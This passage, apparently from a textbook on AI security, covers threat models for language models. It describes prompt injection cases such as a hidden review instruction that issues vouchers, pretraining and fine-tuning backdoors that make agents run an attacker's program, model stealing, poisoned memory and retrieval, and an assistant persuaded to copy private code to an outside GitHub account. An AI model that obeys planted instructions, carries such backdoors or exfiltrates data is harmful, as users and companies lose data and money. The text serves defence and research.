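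Neither reason applies to malware, because a file is malicious for what it does, however many of its bytes the attacker has rewritten, and nobody looks at the bytes. Nasr and colleagues still count changed bytes, but only as a rough measure of how hard an attack is.

### Why the formula doesn't fit text

For language models the limit on δ makes even less sense, because there is no natural distance between two texts. Deleting one word from "do not refund this order" can reverse its meaning, while translating the sentence into French changes every word and keeps the meaning. Someone attacking a chatbot also usually has no original text to stay close to, and can write whatever fits into the context.

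Text also comes in separate pieces, so an attacker can't change a word by 3% the way they can make a pixel 3% brighter. They have to choose whole words or word pieces, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10^94 ways to choose 20 in a row. Zou and colleagues developed a search method for this problem, which Nasr and colleagues adapted. It uses the gradient to shortlist replacements and then tests some of them. The gradient is only a rough guide because a step along it seldom ends on a real word.

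The loss, L, is the hardest part of the formula to replace. A classifier's loss compares its output with a known correct label, but nobody has a formula for whether an answer is harmful. Automated attacks use a stand-in, such as the probability that the answer begins by agreeing to help. The stand-in can mislead, because an answer can begin that way and continue with nonsense.

Evaluators, like attackers, have difficulty telling whether an attack has worked. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gandalf the Red* that, for this reason, evaluations often check whether a prompt looks malicious. A defence can then score well by stopping obvious attempts while missing subtle ones that succeed.

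### What the attacker can see

An attacker who sees more of the system generally needs fewer attempts. There are three common levels of access:

- White-box: the attacker has the weights and can calculate the gradient directly. This is the position of anyone who downloads a model that its developer has published.
- Outputs with scores: the attacker sends inputs and sees the probabilities. By changing one number in a picture and watching the probability move, the attacker can estimate one slope of the gradient. Estimating all 150,528 this way would take about that many queries, though there are more economical methods.
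- Outputs only: the attacker sees the label or the answer and nothing else. Most small changes leave a label as it was, so most queries say little about which way to go.

Both kinds of attacker without the weights are called "black-box" attackers, but these terms are not used consistently. Raff and colleagues give their white-box attacker a copy of the training data as well as the model, whereas Nasr and colleagues give theirs only the model. Raff and colleagues also define a "grey-box" attacker, who knows some of the details. In a threat model, listing exactly what the attacker sees is safer than using one of these labels.

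An attacker who can't see a model's weights can still use gradients by training a substitute model on similar data, attacking the substitute as a white box and trying the result on the real system. This is called a transfer attack, and it is less reliable than attacking the real system as a white box. Raff and colleagues cite an evaluation in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers.

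### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Jailbreaks and prompt injections both use text to make a language model misbehave, but their threat models differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, while in a prompt injection it is a third party and the user is often the victim.

| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | Someone who writes a text that the model will later read |
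| Goal | An answer or action that the developer forbids | An action that the user or operator doesn't want |
| Knowledge | Sees every answer and can revise the next attempt | Often never sees what the model did |
| Capability | Writes whole messages, one after another | Writes one passage among many, such as a product review |
| Likely victims | The public, or the company running the service | The user, or the company running the service |

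Suppose the web shop's chatbot can read product reviews and issue vouchers. A customer who talks it into writing instructions for a weapon has jailbroken it. In a prompt injection, a stranger might hide an instruction in a review of a kettle. When the next customer asks whether the kettle is any good, the chatbot reads the review and sends the stranger a voucher from that customer's account.

A defence against jailbreaks may be useless against prompt injection. A shop can suspend a customer who keeps attempting jailbreaks, but suspending the account where an injection took effect would punish the victim. A filter for dangerous topics may catch a request about weapons but miss "send a voucher to this address", which an honest customer might also ask for. Whether that request is an attack depends on who wrote it, which the words may not reveal.

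Usage also varies here. Pfister and colleagues call both the direct and indirect kinds "prompt attacks", because some authors use "prompt injection" only for the indirect kind. NIST lists "prompt injection" and "indirect prompt injection" separately and places only "prompt injection" under misuse, which is consistent with the user being the attacker in a jailbreak.

### Counting the cost to ordinary users

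A chatbot that refuses everything is safe from jailbreaks but useless. Pfister and colleagues therefore propose a threat model, D-SEC, that describes ordinary users as well as attackers. The researchers work at Lakera, which sells protection for language models, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

D-SEC has three actors: a developer who builds and defends an application, attackers, and users. Attackers and users both interact with the application in sessions that may contain many messages. This lets an attacker learn from each reply or keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

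The developer tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

V = (1 − λ) × Q + λ × R

Q measures security, R measures usefulness to ordinary users, and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that states how much weight the developer gives to usefulness. For Q the authors suggest the share of attackers who never succeed during their session. For R they suggest the share of user sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. Here are three made-up defences:

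| Defence | Q | R | V if λ = 0.5 | V if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.945 | 0.909 |
| Strict | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.962 |
| Refuses everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.900 |

The lenient defence scores higher when security and usefulness count equally, and the strict one scores higher when security counts for nine-tenths (λ = 0.1). With the second weighting, refusing everything scores almost as well as the lenient defence, which suggests that it is a poor choice for a product people are meant to use. The developer has to choose λ, and the right value depends on how much harm one successful attack would do and how many honest users there are for each attacker.

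Pfister and colleagues collected data on attackers through Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password. They didn't have to judge whether an output was harmful, because an attack succeeded only if the player got the password. In late 2024 they randomly assigned players to different models, tasks and orders of defences, and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. The strongest level combined a filter for certain strings, detailed instructions to the model and a separate check in which the same model looked for malicious behaviour. Between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who reached this level beat it, depending on the task.

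The researchers also simulated a defence that ends a session once it has flagged three messages, much as the web shop locks an account after ten wrong passwords. This would have stopped 75% of the attacks that none of the individual defences had caught, because many players had already sent suspicious messages before the one that worked. It would also have ended some legitimate sessions early.

To measure how the defences affected users, the researchers sent the same models 1,000 everyday prompts and 60 borderline ones, legitimate requests that looked suspicious. For most of the defences, the share of requests that got through differed a lot between the two sets. A developer can therefore make almost any defence seem to have little effect on users by testing it on easy prompts. Instructions to guard the password also made the models' answers to everyday prompts shorter, even when nothing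 was blocked, an effect that can't be detected by counting refusals.

Gandalf's players risk nothing, and their only reward is reaching the next level. The researchers count a session as a success for the defence if the player gives up, so a level may look strong partly because players got bored with it. A criminal who expects to make money might keep trying for longer. The researchers acknowledge that the password task is much narrower than what most chatbots do.

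### How realistic are these attackers?

Many security researchers doubt that anyone outside a laboratory attacks machine learning systems in the way the image formula describes. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues sum up this doubt in the slogan "real attackers don't compute gradients." Nasr and colleagues quote the slogan and agree that real adversaries have used gradients to harm a working system in very few cases. The usual explanation is that attackers have easier ways to get the same result. For example, someone who wants to fool an image classifier can change a picture's contrast or try random pictures until one works.

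An attacker can choose the easiest route to a goal, so in Schneier's attack trees the easiest branch determines how hard the goal is to reach. Raff and colleagues apply this reasoning to a well-known scenario in which an attacker subtly alters a medical scan so that a classifier labels a healthy patient as having cancer. Anyone who can access the scan unnoticed could more easily change the patient's record. Malware authors can likewise disguise their files with ready-made "packing" tools, which require no machine learning.

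NIST, however, states that attacks on AI have been "demonstrated under real-world conditions" and are growing more sophisticated. Both claims can be true, because researchers can demonstrate an attack on a real product even if criminals don't use it.

Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry about what outsiders could see or alter in their systems. They looked for people who handled models or data themselves and left out those who only used a service such as ChatGPT.

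In 4.1% of cases, outsiders had access to the model itself and could send it inputs, as a white-box evasion attack requires. The figure rose to 34.6% when only the ability to send inputs was required. The researchers concluded that academic work often assumes too powerful an attacker. For example, most studies of poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data, but only 6.6% of participants said that outsiders could access their training data directly.

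The survey also compared the number of queries that outsiders can make with the number that published black-box attacks need:

| Queries available to outsiders | Share of participants | Published evasion attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
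| No reply | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries. Hardly any participants reported a number in that range, but about 24% reported that outsiders could make more than 1,000 queries, which is enough for these attacks. Grosse and colleagues make a similar point about attacks that copy a model.

These figures measure access rather than successful attacks, and they come from volunteers reporting on their own employers. They are also weak evidence about today's chatbots because of when the survey took place and whom it left out. A survey of this kind also counts a system with fifty users the same as one with a billion.

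### Whether robustness is worth its price

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't try to make their models robust. They estimate that robust training can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation, and the resulting model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Their argument rests on a break-even calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust and p the share of inputs that are attacks. The authors assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, and that the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as any others. If all errors cost the same, and training costs nothing extra, the robust model is worth having only if

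z < p × A

If accuracy is 95% and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate.

The result changes a great deal if an attack costs more than an ordinary error. Raff and his co-authors concede that the difference can be several orders of magnitude, as when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't return the money. If c is the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error, their equation becomes

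z < (p × A × c) ÷ (1 − p + p × c)

With c = 10, the robust model in the example only has to be about 86.3% accurate. The company therefore needs good estimates of p and c, which it seldom has. And p can rise once an attack becomes known, like the rate of thefts from the car dealership.

Raff and colleagues also argue that a company can often reduce the risk without changing the model. In one case, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a tax office's facial recognition, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have had people register in person and receive a cryptographic key. They found fewer alternatives for Cylance, an antivirus program whose machine learning detector ran on customers' own computers. Anyone could take the program apart and find out which strings made a file look harmless, so they considered robust machine learning one of the few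 workable remedies.

They rate white-box attacks in general as impractical, arguing that an attacker who knows everything about a system has probably broken in already and has easier ways to do damage. They say these ratings are their own judgement.

### A gradient attack on Gmail

Two years later, Nasr and colleagues found a white-box attack on Gmail that required no break-in. Gmail checks attachments for malware, and because thorough checks are slow, it uses a neural network called Magika to guess each file's type and send the file to a suitable scanner. Magika is like a language model but much smaller. Google had published it, and Gmail used the same weights as the published version. Anyone could therefore calculate gradients for part of Gmail's defences on their own computer.

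The researchers, most of them at Google, changed files so that Magika would mistake their type and send them to the wrong scanner. They altered only bytes that don't affect how a file works, such as those in comments. Changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases. With Gmail's permission, they also successfully sent a malicious PDF through the real service to their own account.

The 90% is how often they fooled Magika, not how often malware would get through Gmail. For the complete attack, they picked a PDF that popular antivirus programs didn't detect and removed ".pdf" from its name, since Gmail seemed to send files with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. Without the ending, some recipients' computers might not have been able to open the file. The researchers report no criminal use of the method. They do show that a gradient attack can be easier than the usual alternative, which is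 to disguise the malware so well that the specialised scanner misses it.

Nasr and colleagues also tried robust training, which lowered Magika's accuracy from 99% to 97% when they trained it to withstand 10 changed bytes, and to below 90% when they trained it to withstand 15. By Raff's formula, a loss of two percentage points would be worthwhile only if about 2% of all files were attacks of this kind, or about 0.2% if a successful attack did ten times as much harm as an ordinary error. They decided against robust training, partly because even a small loss of accuracy affects millions of users.

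Instead, the researchers limited what an attacker could know. Gmail's private version of the model now scrambles each file with a secret key before examining it, so gradients from the published version no longer help much. Even an attacker who trains hundreds of substitute models must change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. An attacker who obtained the private model and its key could still succeed. The researchers aimed to stop the router from being the weakest part of the system, not to make it completely robust.

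Anyone who relies on the slogan about gradients should also consider attacks on chatbots, which can work without them. More than a million people have played Gandalf since May 2023, and they didn't need the model's weights, scores or any mathematics. If real attackers choose the easiest method, as the sceptics argue, a chatbot's threat model should begin with someone who types messages, reads the replies and tries again.

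## The attack surface of a language model, from training data to tools

Typing messages into a chatbot is only one of the ways an attacker can influence it. Others exist before the chatbot has any users, starting with the web pages in its training data. The table below follows the order in which companies build a language model and put it to use.

| Part of the system | What the attacker must control | What that reaches |
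|---|---|---|
| Collected training data | Some pages on the public web | Every model whose developer collects those pages |
| Fine-tuning data | Some examples from a contractor or a shared data set | Every copy of the fine-tuned model |
| Weight files and software packages | An account that publishes them, or a server that stores them | Everyone who installs them |
| Query interface | An account, or a stolen key to one | The model's answers, and whatever the attacker can infer from them |
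| Retrieved documents | A few documents in the collection that the model searches | Users whose questions bring up those documents |
| Long-term memory | Something the model reads and makes notes on | Later sessions |
| Tools and connectors | Text that a tool returns, or the tool itself | Everything the tool has permission to do |
| Outputs passed to other software | Any earlier part that affects the output | The software that acts on the output |

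### Poisoned web pages

Much of the text used in pretraining, a model's first and largest round of training, comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker who poisons this data usually wants to install a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in its input. The model seems normal in tests that don't include the trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents for large models as for small ones, at least to plant a simple backdoor. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and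 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

With 250 documents the backdoor worked in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the 250 documents contained about 420,000:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

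An attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length to control 0.1% of that text. A larger model is trained on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but it also learns more from each example. This may be why the number of poisoned documents required hardly changes.

But an attacker gains little from making a model output gibberish, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore cautions that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

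Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful backdoor and included the later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poison taught the agents to download and run the attacker's program when they encountered a trigger. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which might well appear in an honest request from an employee.

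Poisoning 0.1% of the training text took roughly 500,000 documents. The researchers gave the agents 32 tries at each request and counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once. The largest agent did so for 92.7% of the requests with the ordinary file path and 10.5% of those with the rare string. If all requests were equally susceptible, the success rates per try would be about 8% and 0.35%. The poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so tests of ability did not reveal the backdoor.

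Success with the file path rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues expect the much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they couldn't afford to test this. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare string worked for only 1.4% of requests, in a single run. Souly and colleagues got a far stronger effect with a tenth as many documents. The two studies used different models and measures, but the comparison suggests that the number of documents an attacker needs depends heavily on what they want the model to do.

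### Poisoned fine-tuning examples

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, so a handful of examples can matter. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught them to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the attack succeed on more than 90% of prompts that contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share in fine-tuning too. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

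Reaching this data is harder than publishing a web page, because developers usually keep it private. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who write the examples, but add that much less research has examined whether this is feasible.

Later training may also undo the damage. In preference training, a developer shows the model pairs of answers and adjusts the weights to favour the better one. Clean preference training switched off the backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning*, but it only reduced the success rate of the one Hu and colleagues had planted in pretraining from 92.0% to 91.3%. Both teams took their preference data from the same collection, which teaches models to avoid harmful answers. The difference may arise because such data directly contradict a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, but probably contain little about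 file paths.

### Weight files and software packages

A company that downloads a model's weight files can't find a backdoor by reading them. Attackers also steal weight files, which give anyone who has them white-box access to the model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, extortionists took models, prompts and source code from companies in several industries in the second quarter of 2026 and threatened to publish the stolen material.

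The software around a model consists largely of other people's packages, which developers install from public collections such as PyPI and npm. A criminal group that Google tracks as UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP, has poisoned packages in both. The group stole access tokens from the memory of automated build systems and used them to publish altered packages that passed automated trust checks. Such checks can confirm which account published a package, but not whether a thief was using the account.

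Another attack used skills, which are add-ons that extend the agent OpenClaw. In February, researchers found that attackers were distributing skills that looked like helpful automation but contained malware, according to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that suspected North Korean hackers attacking cryptocurrency platforms altered a settings file so that the coding agent Claude Code fetched malware whenever it started. None of these three attacks required altering a model's weights.

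### The query interface

Many companies let customers' programs send requests to a model over the internet and receive its answers, sometimes with token probabilities. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used such an interface to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models for under $20.

A model's last layer turns a list of h internal numbers into one score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

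scores = W × g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the list of internal numbers, and W is the layer's table of weights, with l rows and h columns. Suppose l is 100,000 and h is 2,048. Each of the 100,000 scores for a prompt is then a mixture of the same 2,048 numbers. After about 2,048 different prompts, each new list of scores is a combination of earlier lists. An attacker can find h by noting when this starts to happen, and can recover W from the collected lists, except for a change of coordinates that no attacker can determine from outside.

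Carlini and colleagues found that the two models, ada and babbage, had h values of 1,024 and 2,048. For the newer gpt-3.5-turbo they recovered only h, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000. The last layer is a small part of a model, about 2% of the weights in the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, whose design is public. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the 2024 attack, so it no longer works in this form.

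A competitor can also copy a model's abilities without learning any of its weights, by training another model on its answers. iAfrica's *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025* reports that Google blocked more than 100,000 prompts meant to replicate the reasoning of its Gemini model. Google attributed the frequent extraction attempts to companies and researchers rather than to state-backed hackers. The number of blocked prompts doesn't show how many others got through, or whether anyone trained a good copy.

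### Documents, memory and tools

Once a model is in use, other software may search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the model's context. The search ranks documents by relevance rather than trustworthiness, so an attacker can write one that outranks the legitimate ones. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites an experiment in which as few as five such documents, in a collection of more than 10,000, were over 90% effective at corrupting the answers the attacker targeted.

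Some agents also keep notes from one session to the next. In another attack that Chu cites, an attacker who could only send ordinary queries planted false entries in the agent's memory with a 98.2% success rate. A planted entry can do harm only if a later session retrieves it.

That delay makes the attack hard to trace. Suppose a customer sends the web shop's chatbot a receipt containing a hidden instruction, and the chatbot saves a note that this customer's refunds need no checks. Six weeks later, the chatbot reads the note and approves a fraudulent refund. Each session looks routine, so someone who reviews only one of the logs will see nothing wrong.

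Many agents reach their tools through connectors that follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). These connectors can be malicious. The first documented case was a 2025 package called postmark-mcp that secretly copied its users' outgoing emails to someone else, according to Chu, who cites the security company Snyk.

A tool that works as intended can also do damage if an attacker influences the agent that uses it. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a test in which Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. They gave it access to their own account on GitHub, a site for storing code, and the assistant copied the company's private code there. The company's rules allowed connections to GitHub, so nothing blocked the transfer.

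### Outputs that other software acts on

Software that receives a model's output may act on it at once, without the thought a person could give it first, and people who are used to an assistant may not think for long either. Mandiant investigated an intrusion at a software company where an attacker had hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned, and the recommendation was accepted. The attacker then stole login tokens and released a worm, a program that copies itself, into about 100 of the company's code repositories. The worm sent the attacker passwords and source code. The attacker also poisoned one of the company's own packages, which infected the machine of a second employee who installed it.

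Mandiant recommends that companies check every package an assistant suggests against an approved list before anyone installs it. This check would help even if nobody discovered how the attacker had influenced the assistant.

### A chat window and an agent compared

With Manadhata and Wing's three categories, we can count how much tools add to the attack surface. The table compares a chat window without tools to the same model connected to its user's email and a browser. It leaves out the training data, weights and packages because they are the same in both.

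| | Chat window | With email and a browser |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and exit points | 2: receive a message, return an answer | 6: the same two, plus read email, send email, open a page, submit a form |
| Channels | 1: the user's connection | 3: the same one, plus the mail server and the web |
| Untrusted data items | 1: the saved conversation | 4: the same one, plus emails, attachments and web pages |
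| Total | 4 | 13 |

The total roughly triples, but the change is bigger than that. In the chat window, the model reads only what the user writes, but once it can read emails and web pages, it also takes in text written by strangers.

An outside attacker who wants to steal the user's data needs a way to get text to the model and a way to get the data out. The number of possible routes is therefore the number of ways in multiplied by the number of ways out. The answer shown to the user doesn't count as a way out, because the attacker can't see it.

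| Functions | Ways in for a stranger's text | Ways out | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add reading email | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Add sending email | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add opening web pages | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Add submitting forms | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Opening web pages adds the most routes because the page brings in text and the address that the agent requests can carry data out. The number of routes each function adds depends on the order in which a team adds them, but opening web pages is the only one of the four functions that creates a route by itself.

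Some routes also matter more than others. Reading email scores high on Manadhata and Wing's ratio of damage potential to effort because a stranger only has to know the user's address to exploit it. By contrast, someone who has prepared a web page must wait for the agent to open it. Submitting forms may add the most potential damage, for example if the browser is logged in to the user's bank.

Tools also make the older entry points more dangerous. As Chu points out, someone who jailbreaks an agent gains both forbidden text and the use of its tools for the rest of the session. A backdoor from a poisoned web page can do far more harm in an agent that runs commands than in a chatbot.

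### The seven-layer model

Chu's survey of 116 papers proposes the Layered Attack Surface Model (LASM), which divides an agent into seven layers according to what each part tends to trust.

| Layer | What it trusts | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | The trained weights | A jailbreak or a backdoor |
| 2. Cognitive | The agent's own reasoning | A false premise that misdirects its plan |
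| 3. Memory | Whatever a search of documents or notes returns | A poisoned note |
| 4. Tool execution | The results that tools return | Prompt injection through a web page |
| 5. Coordination | Messages from other agents | One compromised agent that corrupts the rest |
| 6. Ecosystem | Installed packages, connectors and models | A poisoned package |
| 7. Governance | Logs, as a record of what the agent meant to do | Harm that nobody can trace |

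Chu also sorts attacks into four classes by the delay between planting and harm. The harm may come at once, later in the same session or in a later session. In the slowest class, the attack lies dormant in the weights or the agent's behaviour drifts gradually. None of the ten security benchmarks in the survey tests attacks from the last two classes, so developers can't use these benchmarks to test their defences against such attacks.

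The finer counts are less reliable. Chu sorted all the papers alone, and nobody checked whether a second person would have sorted them the same way. The survey lists seven combinations of layer and delay for which it found no defence. According to its text, three of them have documented attacks, but its own table of papers has entries for six.

Chu's most striking claim is that a defence at one layer has "zero detection power" against an attack at another. The proof is short. Suppose a filter reads only the user's messages, and an attacker puts malicious text only into the agent's memory. The filter receives the same input whether or not there is an attack, so it raises the alarm equally often:

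P(alarm | attack) = P(alarm | no attack)

If the filter wrongly flags 2% of ordinary messages, it will also flag 2% of the messages during an attack, and its alarms are useless as a warning. The argument needs three assumptions:

- the layers contain different data, with no overlap;
- the defence reads data from its own layer only;
- the attack changes nothing in the data that the defence reads.

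Chu states the first two. In place of the third, the theorem assumes only that the attacker *introduces* the malicious content at a single layer, and the proof then assumes that the other layers look the same as before. This doesn't follow, because the layers pass data to one another. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in the weights, at layer 1, but it does its harm through a command that software at layer 4 can inspect. They recommend checking commands before they run because the agent has to issue the command whatever the trigger was.

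The other two assumptions often fail as well. A filter that reads a model's whole context sees messages, notes and tool results, which come from several layers. Five of the 15 kinds of defence in the survey span two layers; human review, for example, covers both tools and governance. Chu nonetheless considers the second assumption realistic, arguing that most deployed defences read from a single layer.

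A defence can't detect an attack until some effect of it reaches the data the defence reads. A filter on the user's messages won't catch an instruction on a web page, but a check on outgoing email may catch the result. A team can therefore ask what data each defence reads and whether an attack would show up there before it does harm.

### Leaked keys and excessive permissions

Many attackers can most easily get something from an AI system without using any machine learning. A customer's program identifies itself to a model's interface with a key, which works like a password, and the company running the model charges the key's owner for each request. Someone who wants to use an expensive model can steal a key instead of copying the model. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes break-ins of this kind that ran up more than $100,000 in charges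 in a single day, and $1 million in total in the worst cases. In an attack tree for using someone else's model, stealing a key is clearly an easier branch than copying the model, since Carlini and colleagues' much more ingenious attack recovered only one layer of a model.

Such keys are common. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that a single criminal server was managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services. Ordinary programming errors can give a stolen key more access. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* describes an attacker who used a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to language models, to turn restricted keys into full administrator access.

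Excessive permissions matter most once an agent has gone wrong for some other reason. The assistant that copied private code to GitHub was allowed to read the code and upload it to any account on the site. If the company had limited uploads to its own accounts, even a convincing story would not have got the testers the code.

The same kind of limit also helps when there is no attacker. In another of Mandiant's cases, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 requests in under an hour, costing about $50,000. A spending limit would have stopped it even if nobody knew why it was looping.

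Google found that intruders who use AI agents still rely on stolen credentials and unpatched systems, but they operate faster and at greater scale. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also used exposed credentials and software vulnerabilities.

These cases show that ordinary flaws do a great deal of damage, but they don't show what share of the total damage those flaws cause. Google sells security products, and many of the cases come from companies that had already noticed something wrong. Such cases would include a $100,000 bill, which a victim soon notices, but not a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

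Fixing the ordinary flaws would also leave systems open to prompt injection. Mandiant's testers found that it was still a primary way into companies' AI systems, alongside badly set file permissions and weak access controls. Even after a company cancels a leaked key or corrects a permission, its assistant may still follow instructions in a stranger's email.

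## Why language models confuse instructions with data, and designs that limit the damage

An AI assistant may follow instructions in a stranger's email because its language model receives instructions and data in the same form. When a customer asks an online shop's chatbot about a kettle, the model receives the shop's instructions (the system prompt), the customer's question and the kettle's reviews as one sequence of tokens.

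Developers put markers between the parts of a prompt and train models to give the system prompt priority. But the markers are tokens too, and the training only makes a model more likely to obey one part than another. Nothing in how the model calculates its next token stops a sentence in a review from having the same effect as an instruction from the shop. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate can hide a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may do so.

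Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues sum up the problem as "LLM inputs are also LLM commands" (*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, 2025). They report that for the 22 months up to July 2024, users could override the system prompt of OpenAI's leading models with one short sentence telling the model to ignore it.

### Two older forms of the problem

Williams-King and colleagues compare prompt injection to memory corruption. A computer keeps programs and data in the same memory. A program written in C might set aside space for a 20-character name without checking the name's actual length. A longer name then overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which may be information that determines what the program does. Attackers can use such errors to take over a whole system.

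About 70% of reported software vulnerabilities are memory errors, and decades of defences for languages like C haven't eliminated them. The lasting remedies are to prove mathematically that a program is free of such errors, or to write it in a language that prevents them, such as Rust or Python. Williams-King and colleagues conclude that defenders can't win while code and data have no clear boundary, and should build a different environment.

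SQL injection is a closer parallel. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. The web shop's search page might paste a customer's words into a command that means "find products whose name contains ...". If the customer types SQL instead of a product name, the database may carry out a different command, such as one that lists every customer's address.

A parameterised query prevents this. The shop's program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the customer's words separately. The database treats those words only as something to search for, even if they look like a command.

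In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection because developers make the same mistake of joining trusted and untrusted text in both. David C agrees about the cause but considers the comparison dangerous because it leads web developers to expect a similar fix. A language model has no equivalent of the placeholder in a parameterised query, since whatever a developer sends separately still ends up in the same sequence of tokens. David C therefore thinks it may never be possible to fully prevent prompt injection.

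Some researchers have tried to make the model itself separate instructions from data, for example by giving the two different internal representations. Shkolnikov (2026) notes in *Composable Trust for Language Models* that such methods have measured success rates but no proof. He cites two 2026 papers, one with a formal result and one with an informal argument, to support the view that no defence within the model can reduce successful injections to zero.

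A perfect separation would also make assistants less useful. The shop's programmer knows in advance that the customer's words are only a search term. But *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes a user who asks an assistant to update a to-do list with the tasks in a colleague's email. The assistant can't do this unless the email affects what it does.

### The confused deputy

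David C suggests that designers think of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem instead. The deputy is a program that acts on other people's behalf with its own permissions. Norm Hardy introduced the term "confused deputy" in 1988 with the example of a compiler (a program that translates other programs) that had permission to write to a file of customers' bills. A user without that permission told the compiler to save some of its output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

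The shop's chatbot is in a similar position when a stranger's review gets it to issue a voucher. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) credits Greshake and colleagues (2023) with introducing this kind of attack, under the name "indirect prompt injection".

A programmer can fix Hardy's compiler by making it check whether the user may write to the file. David C argues that nobody can fix a language model this way, and calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises designers to assume that an attacker who can get text to the model can use all its tools directly. A company that can't tolerate the risk that remains after limiting those tools may be better off not using a language model for the job.

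### Fewer permissions and fewer combinations

The simplest limits apply to one tool at a time. The software that issues the shop's vouchers could add them only to the logged-in customer's account and cap them at $5. An instruction hidden in a review might still produce a voucher, but the customer would receive it, so the stranger would gain nothing.

Such limits help less when the attacker wants the same kind of action as the user. If a user asks an agent to change a scheduled payment, for example, the agent needs permission to change payments, and an attacker can exploit that permission. *Bounded Agents* (2026) used AgentDojo, a popular test in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while reading text that contains injections. The paper describes 14 cases, 78% of those in one of its analyses, in which the type of action could not distinguish the attack from the legitimate task.

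David C also recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of anyone whose text it processes, a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the shop's chatbot could not issue vouchers while a review was in its context. A customer who asked about a kettle and then wanted a voucher would have to start a new conversation or talk to staff.

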